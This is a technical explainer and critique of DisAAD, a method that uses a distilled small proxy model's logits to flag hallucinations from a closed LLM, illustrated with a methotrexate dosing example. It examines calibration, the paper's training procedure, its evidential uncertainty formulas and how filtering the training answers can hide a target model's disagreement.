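# Risks of using a distilled proxy model to detect a black-box model's hallucinations

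## Why a small model is used to judge a closed one

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write just as smoothly when the text is false as when it is true. Hallucination detectors try to tell the two apart automatically, usually by computing a number that tends to be high when an answer is wrong. Some detectors use a second, much smaller model that developers train to imitate the large one. They then treat the small model's uncertainty as a warning about the large model's answer. Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) propose one such detector, DisAAD, in *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, and caution that it can let hallucinations through.

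The approach suits customers who reach a commercial LLM through an interface that returns little besides text. Many hospitals and law firms are in that position, and their mistakes have serious consequences. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, lists unsafe diagnostic advice, misread case law and non-compliant investment strategies among the possible results. Staff in a busy pharmacy can't check every line an LLM writes, and doing so would defeat the purpose of using one, so they need a way to know which lines to check.

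### A drug-dose question

Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks a commercial LLM for the usual starting dose of methotrexate for an adult with rheumatoid arthritis. The LLM replies "7.5 mg once a day", but the correct dose is 7.5 mg once a week. The reply is fluent and the number is right, but taking that dose daily could kill the patient.

That reply is a hallucination, a fluent but false or unsupported statement by a language model. (Cui and colleagues also call it an "illusion".) The commercial LLM is the target model, and the small open model that imitates it is the proxy model. The detector gives the reply an uncertainty score, and the hospital's software shows a flag if the score is above a threshold the hospital has chosen. If the daily dose scores below the threshold, the pharmacist sees no flag, which is a miss. If the software flags a correct weekly dose from the target, that is a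 false alarm.

Moving the threshold to reduce false flags increases missed hallucinations, and vice versa. Wilson and Akrout (2026), in *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction*, treat the threshold as a setting to tune, trading precision (the share of flags that are right) against recall (the share of hallucinations that are flagged).

It also matters why the reply is wrong. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an LLM that, given identical instructions, sometimes names the target of the cancer drug sotorasib correctly and sometimes incorrectly. The paper calls such arbitrary errors confabulations. An LLM that has learned a false statement from its training data instead repeats the same error on every attempt. The error in the methotrexate reply could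 be either kind, and the pharmacist cannot tell which from one reply.

### Ranking and calibration

Take five replies from the pharmacy's target model, with invented scores.

| Reply | Correct? | Uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|
| A | no | 0.9 |
| B (methotrexate "once a day") | no | 0.4 |
| C | yes | 0.6 |
| D | yes | 0.3 |
| E | yes | 0.2 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the software flags A and C. One is a hallucination and the other is a false alarm, and the software misses the methotrexate error. At 0.35 it catches both errors, still with one false alarm. At 0.7 it raises no false alarms but misses the methotrexate error again.

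Researchers usually want a measure that does not depend on the choice of threshold, and the standard one is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong reply gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. The table has two wrong replies (A and B) and three correct ones (C, D and E), which make six pairs. A outscores all three correct replies, and B outscores D and E but not C. Five of the six pairs are therefore in the right order, and the AUROC is 0.83. A detector that scores at random gets 0.5 on average, and a perfect one gets 1.

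AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, whereas calibration depends on their values. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches the actual rate of correct answers. If it gives ten answers with 90% confidence each and nine are right, it is calibrated on those ten. If six are right, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. A common summary, the expected calibration error (ECE), sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of answers.

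A system can rank problems tolerably well by how likely it is to solve them and still badly misjudge its chances. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated at least 50% likely to settle, and then give each a probability of success. The probabilities were far too high, but more often than not, a conjecture it resolved had a higher probability than one it didn't.

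This difference matters to a hospital that uses a fixed threshold. Halving every score in the table does not change their order, so the AUROC is still 0.83. But no reply then reaches the threshold of 0.5, so the software misses both hallucinations.

### Where a warning can come from

The least expensive way to get a warning is to ask the model how confident it is. The pharmacy's software adds a line to the prompt requesting the probability, from 0 to 100, that the answer is right. This works with any model and adds only a few tokens. However, *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out that the number is just more generated text, and that a model learns from its training data how people express confidence, not how often its own answers are right.

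Commercial models vary a lot in how well their stated probabilities match outcomes. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 of them, three times each. They graded the stated probabilities with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. A system that guesses among four options and always states 25% would get 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both at 0.103, while five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser.

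Newer models still differ in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was much better calibrated. GPT-5.6 Sol also gave nearly all its answers a confidence between 90% and 100%, which leaves a hospital very little room to set a threshold.

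Sampling replaces the stated number with a measured one. Farquhar and colleagues draw ten answers to the same question and group them by meaning, counting two answers as the same if each implies the other. They then compute the entropy of the groups, which they call semantic entropy. In the version that needs only text, with $p_i$ the share of answers in group $i$, this is

$$SE = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

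Semantic entropy is zero if all ten replies agree, and about 0.67 if six give methotrexate weekly and four give it daily. Across 30 combinations of task and model, the full version, which also uses the model's probabilities, averaged an AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy computed over exact wordings. Farquhar and colleagues found that the text-only version performed about as well as the full one. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends semantic entropy as a safety gate in clinical workflows.

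Semantic entropy requires ten extra answers for every question, plus comparisons between them. It also misses errors the target has learned as fact, however many answers are sampled. If the target has wrongly learned that a dose is daily, all ten replies give "day", the entropy is zero, and the error goes undetected. Farquhar and colleagues state explicitly that their method does not address errors of this kind.

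Token probabilities avoid the repeated calls that sampling requires. An LLM computes a probability for each candidate next token, so a single reply can show that "week" and "day" were almost equally likely. Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo (2025), in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, compute the entropy of the top 15 candidates at each token and fit weights to it using answers labelled right or wrong. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, their detector reached AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.86 on four open models of 8 to 24 billion parameters. On a second question set, which was not used for fitting, the AUROCs fell to between 0.65 and 0.73. Each score took around 80 microseconds, compared with at least 10 seconds for a sampling method. This approach, too, can miss wrong answers that the model gives confidently.

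The larger obstacle is that vendors increasingly do not supply the probabilities. When Moslonka and colleagues wrote, OpenAI's interface returned at most 20 candidates per token. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message for the GPT-5 series saying that logprobs, the logarithms of the probabilities, "are not supported with reasoning models". Another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, reports that switching reasoning off restores them. On Google's forum, the user who started *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* reports getting none from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returns them. Anthropic's documentation lists the logprobs field as ignored in its OpenAI-compatible interface. Most of this evidence is users' testimony, and a vendor can change an interface at any time.

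Hidden states, the numbers that pass between a model's layers, are even harder to access, though they seem to hold useful information. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) locates a direction in those states that carries well-calibrated information about accuracy. That direction is almost at right angles to the one that carries stated confidence (cosine similarity below 0.04). The stated confidence a customer can ask for is therefore nearly unrelated to the accuracy signal the customer would want, which only someone with the model's weights can read.

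### What the proxy offers

A proxy gives the pharmacy token-level scores without access to the target's internals. Developers collect the target's answers to a set of prompts in advance and train a small open model on them. DisAAD uses only 1,000 answers to 100 prompts. When the pharmacist asks about methotrexate, the target answers once, and the software passes the question and answer through the proxy. The proxy can run on the hospital's machine, so the software can read every logit (the raw score for each possible next token), and DisAAD computes its uncertainty score from those logits.

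With GPT-4 as the target, Cui and colleagues report that DisAAD achieved an average AUROC of 0.73 over three question-answering benchmarks, using a proxy they estimate at 1% of the target's size. The 1% is a guess, because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size. Other detectors also need only one reply and no access to the target's internals. Wilson and Akrout's detector uses only numerical representations of the text, but its developers have to supply examples that people have labelled as hallucinated or correct. DisAAD's training set needs no such labels, though someone choosing a sensible threshold would probably still want some.

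Cui and colleagues also argue that small models tend to be better calibrated. They infer this from research in which larger, more heavily instructed LLMs gave plausible wrong answers where small ones declined to answer. The evidence is mixed at best. In *ConfidenceBench*, the larger model of a generation consistently had the better Brier score. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, about the size of a typical proxy, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

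Both of those results concern stated confidence, however, which DisAAD does not use. According to the same paper, entropy computed from a model's logits in a single pass separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better than stated confidence does. This supports using the proxy's logits, but it does not show that they carry information about the target's errors, since the two models share no computation and only text passes between them. Anything the proxy reflects about the target, beyond what it already had as a small open model, must come from the distillation training.

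### The authors' warning

Cui and colleagues acknowledge this dependence in the last paragraph of their appendix, under "Potential Risks". They write that the proxy relies on the quality of its training data and that deviations in the uncertainty estimate can "result in the omission of illusion phenomena in critical scenarios". In the pharmacy example, the daily methotrexate dose gets a low score and no flag. They do not say what poor quality would mean. It could be too few medical prompts, false answers from the target that the proxy learns to imitate, or a selection that keeps only the target's most typical replies.

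Their other concern is the discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell the target's answers from the proxy's and whose output is used to train the proxy. They write that a biased discriminator may lead the proxy to overestimate or underestimate the uncertainty of the target's response. The detector then raises false alarms or misses hallucinations, respectively. The authors advise users to be cautious when they train the proxy but don't explain how. The paper's main "Limitations" section mentions neither risk, but covers errors of meaning that token-level scores overlook and the extra training required.

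None of the paper's experiments tests the warning. Cui and colleagues vary the number of training prompts and find that AUROC levels off after about 50. They also track how well the discriminator separates the two models' answers during training, compare the trained proxy with the same small model before training, try three proxy sizes, and vary how many tokens count towards the score. No experiment compares good training data with bad, or trains a proxy against a discriminator with a known bias. AUROC, the paper's main measure, would not change if all scores dropped uniformly, as the halved table shows. ECE might, but only on the benchmarks for which the paper reports it.

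The warning is therefore a reasonable conjecture from people who know the method well, but it is not based on measurements. Evidence for or against it has to come from other work: theory about what imitation training can teach, controlled experiments on distillation, benchmark tests of other proxies, error-rate calculations, and studies of LLMs in medicine and law.

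## How the proxy is trained and how its uncertainty score is computed

Developers train DisAAD's proxy once, then run the scoring stage on every new answer. Cui and colleagues, who presented the method at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026, ran their experiments on two to four consumer graphics cards. They say they did not choose the settings carefully and expect that doing so would improve the results.

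### Collecting the target's answers

The developers start with 100 prompts. Half come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, and half come from the benchmark they will use to test the detector. For the pharmacy's proxy, the second half might be 50 questions about drugs.

The target answers each prompt 15 times, once at a temperature of about 0.01 and 14 times at a temperature above 0.5. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. Near zero, the target almost always picks its most probable token, so the low-temperature answer is close to its default reply. At higher temperatures, it uses less probable wordings more often and sometimes states different facts.

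A filter then removes high-temperature answers that repeat themselves or are too short. Cui and colleagues give "fewer than 15 words" as an example of too short, which would rule out an answer such as "7.5 mg once a week". The developers compare each remaining answer with the default reply by cosine similarity, a measure of how close two texts are in meaning. They keep the default reply and the nine answers most similar to it, and drop any prompt that does not yield ten valid answers. The process produces 1,000 prompt-answer pairs from at least 1,500 calls to the target. The filter selects typical answers without checking whether they are true, so a false reply that the target gives every time enters the distillation set.

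The paper describes this step in more than one way. In the main text, the developers choose the answers that agree best with one another, but in the appendix they compare answers only with the default reply. The printed algorithm also removes answers with high perplexity, meaning those to which a language model assigns low probability. A closed target returns no probabilities, so the perplexity must come from another model, which the paper doesn't name.

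The paper also doesn't say whether the test questions exclude the training prompts. They can't exclude all of them for TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that tend to elicit popular falsehoods. TruthfulQA has 817 questions and 800 were used for testing, so if 50 were used for training, at least 33 were in both sets. The proxy isn't trained on the correct answers, so this is milder than the usual kind of leak. But it is trained on the target's replies to those questions, whereas a hospital's proxy won't have been trained on replies to most of the questions pharmacists ask.

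### Training against a discriminator

The proxy is a Llama 3 model with 1, 3 or 8 billion parameters, and most of the experiments use the 3-billion version. Cui and colleagues leave its original weights alone and train a small add-on, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). For a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $d$ columns, LoRA learns two thin matrices $B$ and $A$ and uses

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

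where $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. The paper sets $r$ to 32. If $d$ is 3,000, the full matrix has 9 million numbers and the two thin ones have 192,000 between them. This makes training on 1,000 answers feasible on modest hardware. The add-ons go into the attention and feed-forward parts of every layer. The final layer, which turns the proxy's internal state into logits, is not on the paper's list.

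Two losses steer the training. The first is the ordinary loss for next-token prediction, which the paper calls the task loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i,j,t}\log\frac{1}{P_\theta\left(y_t^{(i,j)} \mid x^{(i)}, y_{<t}^{(i,j)}\right)}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the add-on weights, $x^{(i)}$ for the $i$-th of $N$ prompts, and $y^{(i,j)}$ for the $j$-th of the target's $M$ answers to it. The index $t$ runs over only the answer's tokens. The loss falls as the proxy gives more probability to the tokens the target wrote. For example, if the target wrote "week", that token adds 0.69 to the sum when the proxy gives it a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 when the proxy gives it 0.9.

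The second loss comes from the discriminator. It reads a prompt with an answer and outputs $D_\phi(x, y)$, its estimate of the probability that the answer came from the target. Its own weights $\phi$ learn from the target's answers $y_B$ and the proxy's answers $y_P$ to the same prompts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{D}(\phi) = -\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i,j}\log D_\phi\left(x^{(i)}, y_B^{(i,j)}\right) - \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i,j}\log\left(1 - D_\phi\left(x^{(i)}, y_P^{(i,j)}\right)\right)$$

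This loss is low when the discriminator gives the target's answers a value near 1 and the proxy's a value near 0. The proxy then pays a penalty for answers that give it away:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i,j}\log D_\phi\left(x^{(i)}, y_P^{(i,j)}\right)$$

An answer that the discriminator thinks has a 10% chance of being the target's costs 2.30, and one at 50% costs 0.69. The proxy's full objective adds the two terms, with a weight $\lambda$ on the second:

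$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(\theta)$$

The paper does not explain how the second term affects the proxy's weights. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a tiny change in it would change the loss. But the discriminator's input is finished text, and a tiny change in the weights alters the probability of writing "week" without altering the word already written. If the developers treat the sampled text as fixed, the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$ with respect to $\theta$ is zero and the proxy learns from the task loss alone.

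There are known ways to avoid this problem. Ye, Dong and colleagues, in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, train a student against a discriminator in much the same way, but use the discriminator as a reward model, so that training makes highly rated answers more probable. Another option replaces each sampled token with a weighted mixture of tokens, through which gradients can pass. In DisAAD, that mixture would also have to be translated from Llama's set of tokens to the discriminator's. Cui and colleagues mention neither approach and don't give a value for $\lambda$, so readers can't work out how strongly the discriminator influences the proxy. This makes it harder to estimate the harm a biased discriminator would do.

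It is unclear even which model is the discriminator. The main text describes it as GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, with only the last three transformer layers left trainable. An appendix discussing the same figure calls it GPT-4. The appendix is probably wrong, because outside researchers can't unfreeze GPT-4's layers and the experiments use GPT-4 as a target. The difference matters a good deal because a model as weak as GPT-2 may well judge answers by style, while GPT-4 could catch factual errors.

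Training alternates between the discriminator and the proxy. The appendix prescribes two discriminator updates for every proxy update, but the printed algorithm shows one. Training stops when the discriminator can no longer tell the proxy's answers from the target's. This is measured by a "prediction gap", the difference between the discriminator's confidence on the proxy's answers and on the target's, which narrows to about 0.005. Between steps 30 and 70, the similarity scores of 100 validation samples also shift to above 0.9. The algorithm saves the version of the proxy that performs best on validation data, but "best" is not defined. Whether fooling the discriminator means that the proxy has learned the target's uncertainty depends on what the discriminator can detect.

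### Scoring an answer

After training, the proxy needs only the pharmacist's question and the target's reply to output a set of logits at each position in the reply. After "7.5 mg once a", for instance, it outputs a logit for "day", another for "week", and one for each of the many thousands of other tokens.

DisAAD treats the largest of these logits as amounts of evidence. If $z_{t,k}$ is the $k$-th largest logit at position $t$, then

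$$\alpha_k = \max(0, z_{t,k}), \qquad \alpha_0 = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k$$

The cut-off $K$ excludes the long tail of tokens with very low logits, though the paper doesn't state the value of $K$. The $\alpha_k$ are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over sets of probabilities. For two tokens, it describes how plausible a 70/30 split is compared with, say, a 60/40 split. Its parameters behave rather like counts. Parameters of (7, 3) and (700, 300) both give an average split of 70/30, but the larger parameters concentrate the distribution tightly around that average.

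The score needs two quantities from this distribution. Aleatoric uncertainty (AU) is the entropy of the next token, averaged over all the splits that the Dirichlet allows:

$$AU_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k\left(\psi(\alpha_0+1)-\psi(\alpha_k+1)\right), \qquad s_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0}$$

Here $s_k$ is a token's share of the total evidence. The digamma function $\psi$ is easy to handle when its argument is a whole number, because the difference $\psi(m+1)-\psi(n+1)$ equals $H_m - H_n$, where $H_n = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}$. AU is high when several tokens have similar amounts of evidence. Epistemic uncertainty (EU) depends only on the total:

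$$EU_t = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\alpha_k+1)}$$

This equals $1/(\text{average evidence} + 1)$, so an average of 15 gives an EU of 1/16. Cui and colleagues define the reliability of a token as $R_t = -AU_t \cdot EU_t$. To score the whole answer, they average $R_t$ over the least reliable 20% of its tokens, arguing that a few tokens carry most of the risk and that including tokens such as commas would dilute the score. Dropping the minus sign turns reliability into an uncertainty score that the pharmacy can compare with its threshold.

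*Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced the formulas for models with publicly readable logits. Huan Ma and Changqing Zhang worked on both papers. The original defined reliability as $1/(AU \cdot EU)$, which ranks single tokens in the same order as the version with the minus sign. That version appears in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025), which uses the method as a baseline.

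Both papers read the two quantities together, but they disagree about one of the four combinations.

| AU | EU | Cui and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | lacks knowledge, prediction uncertain | no idea of an answer: unreliable |
| low | high | confident despite gaps in knowledge | lacks knowledge but has a suitable answer: reliable |
| low | low | strong knowledge and high confidence | knows the best answer: reliable |
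| high | low | knows more than one reasonable answer | knows several suitable answers: reliable |

The second row is disputed. Cui and colleagues call it overconfidence and illustrate it with a wrong answer. Ma and colleagues count it as reliable in their question-answering experiments, although they say elsewhere in the paper that it carries some risk. The formula matches Ma and colleagues' experiments, because the product is close to zero whenever AU is, whatever EU may be. A target model that has learned the wrong dose and states it firmly could easily produce this combination in a proxy that imitates it well, and the software would then not flag the answer.

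Neither paper discusses another consequence of the equations, which use the logits at a position but not the token the target wrote there. For example, "7.5 mg once a day" and "7.5 mg once a week" are identical up to the last word, so at that word the proxy produces the same logits for both and DisAAD gives both the same AU and EU. The scores can differ only at later tokens, if the reply continues and the different word changes the proxy's logits. The score at the decisive word therefore measures how uncertain the proxy was about which word would come there, regardless of how probable it rated the word the target wrote. Entropy has the same limitation. The log-probability of the written token does not, and Cui and colleagues could have used it, since the proxy computes it anyway.

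### Why logits and not probabilities

Logits are usually turned into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. Ma and colleagues argue that this division discards useful information. They imagine one model trained on three examples of a question, with answers a, b and c, and another trained on 3,000 examples, with the answers falling into the same three groups. Both models might give each answer a probability of one third, but the second model's probabilities are based on far more evidence. If its logits are larger, they reflect that difference.

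Low probability can also mean that many answers are right. When Ma and colleagues asked LLaMA-2 to name a US president, the most probable first token had a probability of only 0.377, because the rest was split among Obama, Lincoln and others. Asked about the future of the universe, the same model gave a high probability to the only hypothesis it had learned. A detector that relies on probabilities would rate the answer about the universe as more reliable than the name of a president. If the logits for several presidents are all high, EU is low and the product stays small, which is what a user would want.

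The experiments give the idea some support. On TruthfulQA, the logit score beat the best other method by 2.4 to 7.5 points of AUROC (on a scale of 0 to 100) across six LLaMA models. Those results counted an answer as correct if BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity to a reference answer, exceeded 0.5. When Ma and colleagues had another language model judge correctness instead, the logit score led by 1.4 to 4.3 points on five of the models and virtually tied with the text-only version of semantic entropy on the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. With this change, the logit score's AUROC for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 fell from 79.8 to 61.9.

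Cui and colleagues make a similar comparison for DisAAD. Averaged over their three benchmarks, the logit score had a higher AUROC than entropy for every target, by 0.01 to 0.05. With Qwen3-32B as the target, however, entropy did better on two of the three benchmarks. The raw logits of a small Llama model do seem to contain some information, but it's less clear that this information is about the target.

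### Three pairs of logits with the same probabilities

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to every logit multiplies every term by $e^{10}$, which cancels when softmax divides by the total. The DisAAD score has no such cancellation. The calculation below, which appears in neither paper, applies the equations above to a two-token vocabulary with three invented pairs of logits. The first logit in each pair is 6 higher than the second.

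| Logits | Probabilities | AU | EU | AU × EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 0) | 99.75%, 0.25% | 0 | 0.250 | 0 |
| (8, 2) | 99.75%, 0.25% | 0.455 | 0.167 | 0.076 |
| (18, 12) | 99.75%, 0.25% | 0.657 | 0.063 | 0.041 |

For the middle row, the evidence values are 8 and 2, which total 10. AU is $0.8(H_{10}-H_8) + 0.2(H_{10}-H_2) = 0.8 \times 0.211 + 0.2 \times 1.429 = 0.455$. EU is 2 divided by 12.

A proxy with any of these three pairs would write the same text with the same frequency. Yet if the pharmacy sets its threshold at 0.05, the software flags the middle pair and passes the other two. AU, which should describe the spread among plausible tokens, also changes. For the pair (18, 12), it is close to its two-token maximum of 0.693, although the proxy gives one of the tokens a probability of 99.75%. This is because the formula divides each logit by the sum of the logits, which gives 60% and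 40%, while softmax exponentiates the logits first.

A shift in the logits can also change the order of two answers' scores. For example, a token with logits (8, 2) scores higher than one with logits (6, 0). Adding 2 to every logit changes the first token's logits to (10, 4) and the second's to (8, 2). Their scores are then 0.071 and 0.076, so the order has reversed. A general drift in the proxy's logits could therefore change AUROC as well as the number of flags, whereas halving every score, as in the pharmacy table earlier, does not change AUROC.

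Part of the problem is that the formulas use $\alpha$ inconsistently. The AU formula treats the $\alpha_k$ as the Dirichlet parameters, while the EU formula first adds 1 to each. Dirichlet parameters must also be greater than zero, so the pair (6, 0) does not strictly define a distribution. Adding 1 in both formulas removes the zero score, but the three products become 0.081, 0.087 and 0.041, so the same probabilities still give scores that differ by a factor of two.

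The two training losses can't correct this. The task loss uses only the proxy's probabilities, which are the same for all three pairs, and the discriminator receives only text sampled from those probabilities. Training never uses the target's logits. The absolute level of the proxy's logits starts wherever Llama's original training left it, and the add-on weights can then move it as a side effect of other changes. A short round of fine-tuning should produce a shift far smaller than 10, and real shifts would not be uniform across tokens. But Cui and colleagues do not report the proxy's logits before and after training, so the size of the drift is unknown.

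### Does training give logits a meaning anyway?

Ma and colleagues anticipate this objection. They note that logits of [20, 18] and [30, 28] give the same probabilities (0.88 and 0.12), but argue that gradient descent limits the logits' scale during training. To support this, they rewrite the cross-entropy loss, which DisAAD uses as its task loss, as the sum of two parts. One is the classification loss from evidential deep learning, a family of methods in which a network learns to output Dirichlet parameters directly. The other, they say, constrains the size of the logits.

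The algebra is correct but doesn't serve its purpose, because it adds a term that depends on the scale and then subtracts the same term. When all the logits shift by the same amount, each part of the loss changes, but the changes cancel exactly. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to each logit is that token's probability, minus 1 for the correct token. These derivatives sum to zero over the vocabulary, so the loss gradient has no component in the direction that raises every logit equally. *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) proves a related lemma that cross-entropy approaches zero if and only if the margin between the correct logit and all the others grows without limit. Shifting every logit equally leaves these margins unchanged.

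An appendix by Ma and colleagues goes further, with a theorem that the total evidence in the top $K$ logits always increases during training, so that EU falls as the model learns. With a learning rate of $\eta$, one training step raises the correct token's logit by $\eta(1-p)$, where $p$ is its probability, and lowers every other logit by $\eta$ times that token's own probability. Summed over the top $K$ tokens, the gain is

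$$\Delta\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k = \eta\left(1-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\right)$$

That is $\eta$ times the probability left outside the top $K$. A model that has learned a topic puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens, so the gain is close to zero. In the two-token example it is exactly zero, and no number of such steps could turn (8, 2) into (18, 12). The theorem also assumes that the correct token is already among the top $K$, and if it isn't, the total goes down. The proof also treats each logit as if training could adjust it separately, but in an LLM all the logits come from shared weights.

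The scale of the logits may still be informative in practice. Shared weights, initialisation and the optimiser all influence how large logits become, and familiar text may well end up with larger ones, as the AUROC gains suggest. But the mathematics doesn't guarantee this, so the scale needs to be tested on each model, and tested again on a proxy after distillation.

### The dispute over evidential uncertainty

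Evidential deep learning had critics before anyone applied it to LLM logits. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022) examined the version that predicts numbers instead of classes. They found gaps in its mathematical basis and concluded that it is a heuristic, not an exact measure of uncertainty, although it often works, as their title indicates.

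*Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning* (Davies, Cerutti and colleagues, 2023) examines image and text classifiers in which the total evidence was supposed to measure how familiar the input was to the network. In some cases, the total evidence could be used to tell one class from another. The paper argues that evidential deep learning couples aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and traces the coupling to differences in the loss functions, in particular whether training includes out-of-distribution examples. DisAAD's formulas also couple the two, because shifting the logits changes both.

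*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) makes a more general criticism. It finds that in classification, regression and count models, the training loss may not have a unique solution and training may not reach one, and it concludes that the resulting epistemic measures are relative rather than absolute. On that reading, a high EU can mean that an input is less familiar to the network than other inputs, but a value of 0.2 has no fixed meaning, so a hospital that retrained its proxy could not assume that the old threshold still applied.

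*Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024), which is also sceptical of evidential learning, reviews earlier critiques and reports that errors in the proofs invalidate some of the main arguments in the critique that began the theoretical debate. Defenders of evidential learning mostly accept the theoretical objection but argue that the method is still useful. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which estimates relevance from user clicks, cites proofs that the ideal solution under an evidential loss puts all its weight on a single point, leaving no epistemic uncertainty to measure. The paper acknowledges that its own training would in theory lead to the same solution. In practice, it stops training early and adds entropy regularisation, which rewards the network for spreading its confidence over several explanations. It defends the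 result as a useful proxy for uncertainty.

That defence helps DisAAD only a little, because the critics and defenders are both discussing networks trained with an evidential loss, and DisAAD's proxy isn't. It is trained with cross-entropy and the discriminator's penalty, and the Dirichlet formulas are applied only afterwards. It also has no entropy regularisation, and its stopping rule depends on the discriminator, not the spread of the evidence. *Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) instead trains a small student model to output a Dirichlet distribution as part of the distillation, and describes this as compatible with black-box LLMs. The objections to evidential learning still apply to that student, but its training includes a term that concerns the amount of evidence.

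Ma and colleagues write that their method "cannot estimate the uncertainty of the distilled models", a limitation that bears directly on DisAAD. They explain that distilled models learn from a larger model's probabilities and often rescale their logits in the process, so the logits no longer reflect the strength of the evidence. DisAAD's proxy may be less affected, because it learns from the target's text rather than its probabilities and its add-on weights leave most of the original model in place. But it is still a distilled model, and Cui and colleagues apply the logit score to it without mentioning the limitation.

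## What theory says about the training answers and the discriminator

The proxy learns about the target from the answers in the distillation set, and also from the discriminator if the second loss affects the proxy's weights. For several faults in the answers or the discriminator, short calculations from the method's rules show whether each one makes the uncertainty score too high or too low.

### How selection removes disagreement

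The task loss is lowest when the proxy's probabilities match the frequencies in the distillation set. If six of ten training answers continue "7.5 mg once a" with "week" and four with "day", the proxy minimizes the loss by giving "week" a probability of 60% and "day" 40%. If the developers remove some of the "day" answers, the proxy learns a lower probability for "day".

Suppose the target's 15 answers to a dosing question have three meanings: nine say weekly, four say daily and two say every other day. The entropy of the meanings, by the formula Farquhar and colleagues use for semantic entropy, is

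$$-0.600\ln 0.600 - 0.267\ln 0.267 - 0.133\ln 0.133 = 0.93$$

in nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. The developers then keep the default reply and the nine answers most similar to it. Assume that the default reply says weekly and that similarity follows meaning. The other eight weekly answers are nearest, so only one place is left, and a daily answer takes it. The training answers now split nine to one, with an entropy of 0.33 nats. The proxy learns from a target that seems 90% sure when it was 60% sure, and the third meaning has disappeared.

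The same calculation for other splits, again with the default reply in the largest group:

| Meanings among 15 answers | Entropy (nats) | Meanings among the 10 kept | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 10, 5 | 0.64 | 10 | 0 |
| 9, 4, 2 | 0.93 | 9, 1 | 0.33 |
| 6, 5, 4 | 1.09 | 6, 4 | 0.67 |

The second row is the most worrying because a target that contradicts itself a third of the time produces the same training data as one that never does. A hospital couldn't fix this by lowering its threshold, as it could if scores were uniformly low, because no threshold separates two questions whose training answers look alike.

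All this depends on the similarity measure reflecting meaning, which it may not do. "7.5 mg once a week" and "7.5 mg once a day" share nearly every word, so the measure could easily place them closer together than two weekly answers with different phrasing. Selection would then sort answers by phrasing and leave the split between "week" and "day" largely unchanged. The loss is likely to be greater where different meanings come with different text, as with two rival diagnoses and the reasoning behind each.

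The default reply also doesn't have to belong to the largest group, because picking the most probable token at each step doesn't always lead to the most common meaning. If the default reply were one of the four daily answers, the ten survivors could be four daily, four weekly and two every other day. Their entropy would be 1.05 nats, slightly more than the original 0.93, so selection can increase the apparent doubt, although it will usually reduce it.

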